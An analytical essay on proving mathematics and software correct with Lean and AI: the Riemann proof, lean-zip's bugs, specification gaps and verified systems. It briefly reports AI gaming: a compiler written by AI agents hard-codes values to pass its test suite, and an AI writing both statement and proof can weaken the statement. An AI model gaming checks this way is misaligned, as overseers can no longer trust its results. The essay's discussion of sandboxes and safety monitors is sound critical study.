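The biggest test came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all points where the zeta function equals zero have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reported that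 all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the independent checker nanoda had accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

The community certified the proof a day after the release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers copied it into a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, some of them formally verified, accepted the result.

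De Moura's claim is strongest here, because experts could be sure of a proof that none of them had read. They had agreed on a short statement of what it had to show long before anyone offered them a proof.

### What "checked in Lean" leaves to people

Few theorems come with such a well-prepared statement. For AI-written Lean in general, Buzzard proposes four questions, the same ones the community used for the Riemann proof:

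1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Software can do nearly all the work on the last three. The first usually needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject.

A small slip in a definition shows why. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless formalization might read:

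```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → 1 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ p

def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : Nat, n > 1 →
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ 2 * n = p + q
```

The author meant that the only divisors of p are 1 and p, but the code only requires every divisor to lie between 1 and p, which is true of any number above 1. Every such number therefore counts as prime, and the "conjecture" can be proved in one line by taking p = q = n. For example, 100 = 50 + 50 would count as a sum of two primes. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, and adding more checkers would not help.

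Errors that make a formal statement false are easier to notice. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement without an error, but nobody can prove it, and someone trying to would eventually find the mistake.

In other cases, the Lean code is fine but proves something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI supplied code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases it doesn't state the main result at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

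Some statements are also long. De Moura says Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to fully cover modern research mathematics. That may be true, but each definition can take a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a definition that wrongly left out a group would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But if a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem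 would be weaker than intended and the proof could still go through.

Even the mechanical questions can take some effort to answer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and told the company he could make no claims about it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

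The fourth question covers Lean's logic as well as bugs in its checkers. Most mathematicians learn to treat set theory as the foundation of their subject, but Lean uses type theory. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A mathematician who accepts those axioms therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic in particular.

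### Correct, but does anyone understand it?

Some mathematicians object that understanding matters more than certainty. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, starts from a line by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." As McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*, no human has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and Buzzard commented that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

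In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at UQAM in Montreal, makes a related complaint. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, and says he won't know they are true until he has studied them himself. This seems too strict, since mathematicians have always relied on results they never checked, and anyone can rerun a Lean check, unlike a referee's report. But he's right that rerunning it teaches them no mathematics.

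De Moura says that people understand a subject far better after formalizing it, and the Liquid Tensor team's simplifications support him. When an AI does the formalizing, nobody gets that benefit automatically. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) therefore asked his colleagues to care less about being first and more about "proof digestion". This includes exposition, refereeing and finding a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

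De Moura told The Peterman Pod that there will always be people who polish proofs to communicate ideas to others, just as some people still make furniture by hand although machines can do it. He also thinks people will keep choosing the questions, because mathematics with no connection to human purposes would be "some alien thing". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, who advises the Lean FRO, similarly says that Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but a journal can't use it to decide whether the result is interesting.

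This is a fair answer to the fear that mathematicians will have nothing to do, but it is less effective against Tao's concern, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), that AI may produce proofs faster than the community can check, explain and absorb them. Handmade furniture survives as a luxury, but craftsmen don't remake everything factories produce. If the comparison holds, people will understand a carefully chosen few of the new theorems and rely on Lean's checks for the rest.

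In the same August 2026 interview, de Moura said there was no evidence yet that AI could come up with new mathematical concepts. He pointed out that the unit distance result disproved a conjecture without introducing new theory. He added that he "would not bet against AI here". Within four months, AI had produced OpenAI's 722 papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

His remark was about concepts, and a proof can settle a famous problem without introducing new ones. Still, mathematicians had tried the existing ideas on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it would be surprising if 17 million lines contained nothing new. Lean can't show whether they do, because its kernel checks a deep new idea the same way as a routine calculation. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed a more direct experiment, which he calls the AlphaZero Test. A theorem prover would get only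 the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, without outside data or theory. The known proof relies on some of the most demanding tools of twentieth-century geometry, so a system that succeeded would have had to reinvent those tools or find something to replace them.

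## Proofs for software written by AI

Programmers mostly rely on code review and tests, then fix the bugs that users find. In his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that this routine will break down as AI takes over coding. Google and Microsoft were already reporting that AI wrote 25–30% of their new code. People can't review code as fast as AI produces it, and many stop reading it closely once it is right most of the time. Even careful reviewers miss bugs. For two years, they missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of users.

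Tests aren't enough, because they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. An AI may also pass them without solving the problem. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile the database SQLite, but he says it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

Some faults don't affect a program's answers. Suppose an AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections, and the new code runs slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. Every answer is correct, but an attacker who times the responses may be able to work out the key. A proof that the running time does not depend on the key would rule out this attack.

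The obstacle to such proofs has been the effort they require. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that verifying a program normally took about ten times as long as writing it, and that later changes to the program could break the proofs. AI can now write and repair them. He therefore expects engineers to concentrate on specifications, while AI writes the code and proves that it meets them. Kleppmann (2025) had made a similar forecast in *Prediction* in December, adding that he would take AI code that had been proved correct over handcrafted code "any day".

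### Who controls the checker

De Moura also insists that the proof checker be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI. A company that sells both has a conflict of interest, because it gains when its own AI's code passes.

De Moura's position is awkward because his employer, Amazon, develops AI models and is the Lean FRO's largest donor. Lean's openness limits the risk, since independent checkers such as nanoda could expose a kernel that someone had tampered with.

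Donors can more easily influence what Lean's developers work on. De Moura told The Peterman Pod that the nonprofit had lacked the money to pursue software verification seriously, and that Amazon's donation was meant to speed up this work. Many users would welcome that, but Amazon wants it too. To his credit, he writes that the mission will have succeeded even if something better replaces Lean.

### The lean-zip experiment

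The essay's main evidence is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO gave the job to Claude, with no special training for proofs and little human guidance. It had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at the core of zlib.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved key properties of it.
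4. AI agents wrote faster versions and had to prove that they still behaved correctly.

The first three steps took about a week. De Moura says he would have called this impossible six months earlier. The proof is 32,000 lines long, according to AI Engineer (2026).

With shorter names, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
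    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The argument `hsize` is a proof that the data is within the size limit.

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Lean must check that a function will eventually stop, and one way to ensure this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at each step. Claude picked a size limit that guaranteed enough fuel. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In June, slides from the Lean FRO (2026) gave a newer version of the theorem that lets the caller choose the maximum size.

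The fourth step is an attractive use of proofs because agents can try risky optimizations and Lean rejects any that break the theorem. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) cites a benchmark on 212 MB of files, which a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds to compress and lean-zip only 4.57. Some other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip needed more memory.

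### What the theorem leaves open

A compressor that does nothing also satisfies the theorem:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data
```

A compressor that never made data smaller could still satisfy the theorem, as long as decompression returned the original. Lean-zip does make data smaller, but its developers know this from tests, not from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's files. If the compressor and decompressor both implemented the zlib standard incorrectly in the same way, decompression would still return the original data.

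The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed. An attacker can send any bytes, and the decompressor could return nonsense for malformed input without violating the theorem.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the blogger kirancodes reported using a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude then used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code after more than 105 million runs, but it did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

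One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a specification. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the actual file size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to make a program unavailable to its users, which is called a denial of service.

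The other bug was in Lean's C++ runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then gets only 23 bytes but can read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. When the post appeared, every released version of Lean had this bug and a fix was pending.

The post's title is a little unfair, since neither bug contradicts anything Lean had proved. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called lean-zip "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". But the runtime bug limits de Moura's advice that people need to trust only the kernel. Trusting the kernel is enough for a theorem in mathematics, but a verified program has to run, so its users also depend on the compiler, the runtime and the operating system.

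### Verifying code in other languages

Very little software is written in Lean. De Moura describes two ways to verify the rest: translating a program into Lean, or building a model of its programming language inside Lean.

Aeneas translates Rust functions into Lean so that engineers can prove theorems about them. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, gives an example from a cryptography library. A Rust function stores a very large number in five 64-bit parts and reduces it to a smaller number that is equivalent for the calculation. The specification requires that each part of the result stay within a bound, and that the result and the input differ by a multiple of a fixed prime p. If p were 7, 23 could become 2, because they differ by 21. The Rust code is optimized for speed and hard to follow, but the specification is short.

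With a model, the program becomes a piece of data in Lean, and Lean definitions specify what each instruction does. The Lean FRO tested this approach on a tiny language. The test program reads a number into b and copies it to a. It then repeats two commands:

- a := a + a
- a := a − b

If the input is 5, a goes from 5 to 10 and back to 5 in every round, so it always ends up equal to the input. A person can see this at once, but in Lean's standard tactic framework the time needed to prove it grew faster than the number of rounds. The FRO built a new framework, SymM, in which the time grows in proportion to the program's length, at least up to 1,000 rounds. De Moura says the example is typical of software verification, which involves enormous statements and shallow arguments, whereas mathematicians tend to prove short statements with deep arguments.

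Both methods add a component that must be trusted, since Aeneas could mistranslate the Rust code and a model of the language could be wrong. One can also skip both and ask an AI to read the program and write its own Lean version. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, did this with the company's toolkit for building agents and got 16 proposed fixes from a few prompts.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome those fixes but point out that any proofs are about Claude's interpretation of the code, which may leave something out. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but they also have evidence. When researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements the Raft algorithm, it essentially returned the specification from the original Raft paper. In tests of leading models, such specifications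 scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

### What teams have proved so far

De Moura's essay lists Cedar, AWS's system for deciding who may access what, as verified. AWS proved properties of a Lean model of Cedar, for example that the model refuses any request that no rule permits. AWS then runs the model and the production Rust code on many random inputs and compares the answers, so the evidence that the Rust code matches the model comes from testing.

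AWS uses SampCert to generate the random noise that hides individuals in statistical data. SampCert's developers wrote it in Lean and proved that the noise has the right distribution. They still have to trust the tool that converts the Lean code into the deployed version.

Microsoft is rewriting its SymCrypt cryptographic library in Rust and verifying parts of it with Aeneas. AI helps with the proofs, while experts remain responsible for important specifications and assumptions.

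Signal Shot is a more ambitious project by the messaging service Signal, Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO to verify both Signal's encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The April plan was to prove the protocol secure and individual functions correct, then connect those results, and finally address whole sessions and combinations of protocols. People write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. This was mostly a plan, though Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* had already described proofs, made with other tools, for the core of one new component.

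In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library. Keles explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that working with machine instructions removes the need to trust the compiler and allows one model of the machine to work for programs from many languages.

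The largest project so far took the same approach. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz service into specifications, so that "none of the inputs we tried crashed" became "no input under 64 MB can cause a crash". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply to 239 test entry points on a modelled computer. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

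The usual comparison is seL4, an operating system kernel that experts verified by hand. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines. This strongly supports de Moura's claim that AI makes proofs much easier to produce, but the comparison overstates AI's achievement. The seL4 team proved that their code does exactly what its specification requires, while Claude's no-crash proofs could hold even for a library that always returned the wrong answer. Claude also wrote its proofs in Rocq, so they show that AI can write proofs at scale but don't show that engineers need Lean to benefit.

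### Finding the right specification

Anthropic and Theorem had an easy starting point, because nobody wants a library to crash. Other requirements are harder to specify, and many teams only discover what their software should do by building it. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because no formula defines a good seat. De Moura says Lean as a whole has no full specification, partly because users keep asking for changes to tools such as its simplifier.

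His best answer is to use a slow, obvious program as the specification. Suppose a company wants to check a list of a million account numbers for duplicates. An obvious program compares every pair, which takes up to 500 billion comparisons. A faster one sorts the list and compares only neighbours. The AI writes the fast program and proves that it gives the same answer as the slow one for every list, so people need to understand only the slow one.

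This works well for databases, compression and much of cryptography. It doesn't help with a user interface, because a slow version would be no easier to define. It also checks only the output, so it wouldn't detect a library leaking its key through timing.

Someone still has to check the specification, because an AI that writes both the statement and the proof can make the statement easier to prove. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true once the statement is fixed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty software specifications.

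De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them, but his warning to mathematicians about AI summaries also applies to these explanations.

### From proved parts to a proved system

De Moura wants to rebuild the most important software, including cryptography, databases and compilers, layer by layer. He says engineers could verify each part separately and "know the whole is sound" if the parts have proofs against a shared specification.

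Meeting that condition takes work. Suppose a verified backup program passes a two-gigabyte file to the original lean-zip. Both programs have proofs, but lean-zip's theorem applies only below one gigabyte, so the proofs don't guarantee that the user can recover the file. Lean exposes this gap only if an engineer tries to prove something about the combined system, because applying the theorem requires a proof that the file is small enough.

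Software parts that are each correct can be insecure when combined. Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is. If a program compresses a message before encrypting it, the length reveals how repetitive the message was. An attacker who can add text to the message can insert a guess at part of a secret and see whether the result gets shorter. In 2012 researchers used this attack, known as CRIME, to steal login cookies from encrypted web connections. Proofs that the compressor and the cipher each work correctly would not have prevented the attack.

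So de Moura's claim holds only for properties that someone has stated for the whole system and proved from the guarantees of its parts. Signal Shot's plan has separate stages for this work. Keles would like people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead list which properties they have proved and what they still have to trust.

### Can proofs make AI itself safe?

De Moura's October interview with Lorica also covered the verification of AI agents, sandboxes and security policies. A sandbox is software that restricts what another program can do. "The agent cannot change files outside this folder" is a precise requirement, and engineers could prove, without understanding the agent's neural network, that a sandbox enforces it. But the agent could still do harm through actions the sandbox allows, such as sending a fraudulent email if email is permitted.

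Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. Tegmark is a co-author, but de Moura's work with him on Signal Shot doesn't imply that de Moura supports the proposal.

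In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs are only as good as the model, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, researchers would need an extraordinarily accurate model of the human body. The proposal allows for uncertainty, so a proof might show only that the probability of harm is low. But that probability would also come from the model, and would be wrong if the model left out an important way for the sequence to cause harm.

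Harm is hard to define even when a chatbot only answers questions. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk in which Erik Meijer, a programming language designer, tried to write a contract requiring that a proper question receive a safe answer. Dafny and Lean can both express the contract, but neither can determine what "proper" and "safe" mean. De Moura similarly writes in his February essay that the specification of an AI safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic". He claims only that a public specification lets people see what its authors chose, not that formal methods can settle whose values those should be.
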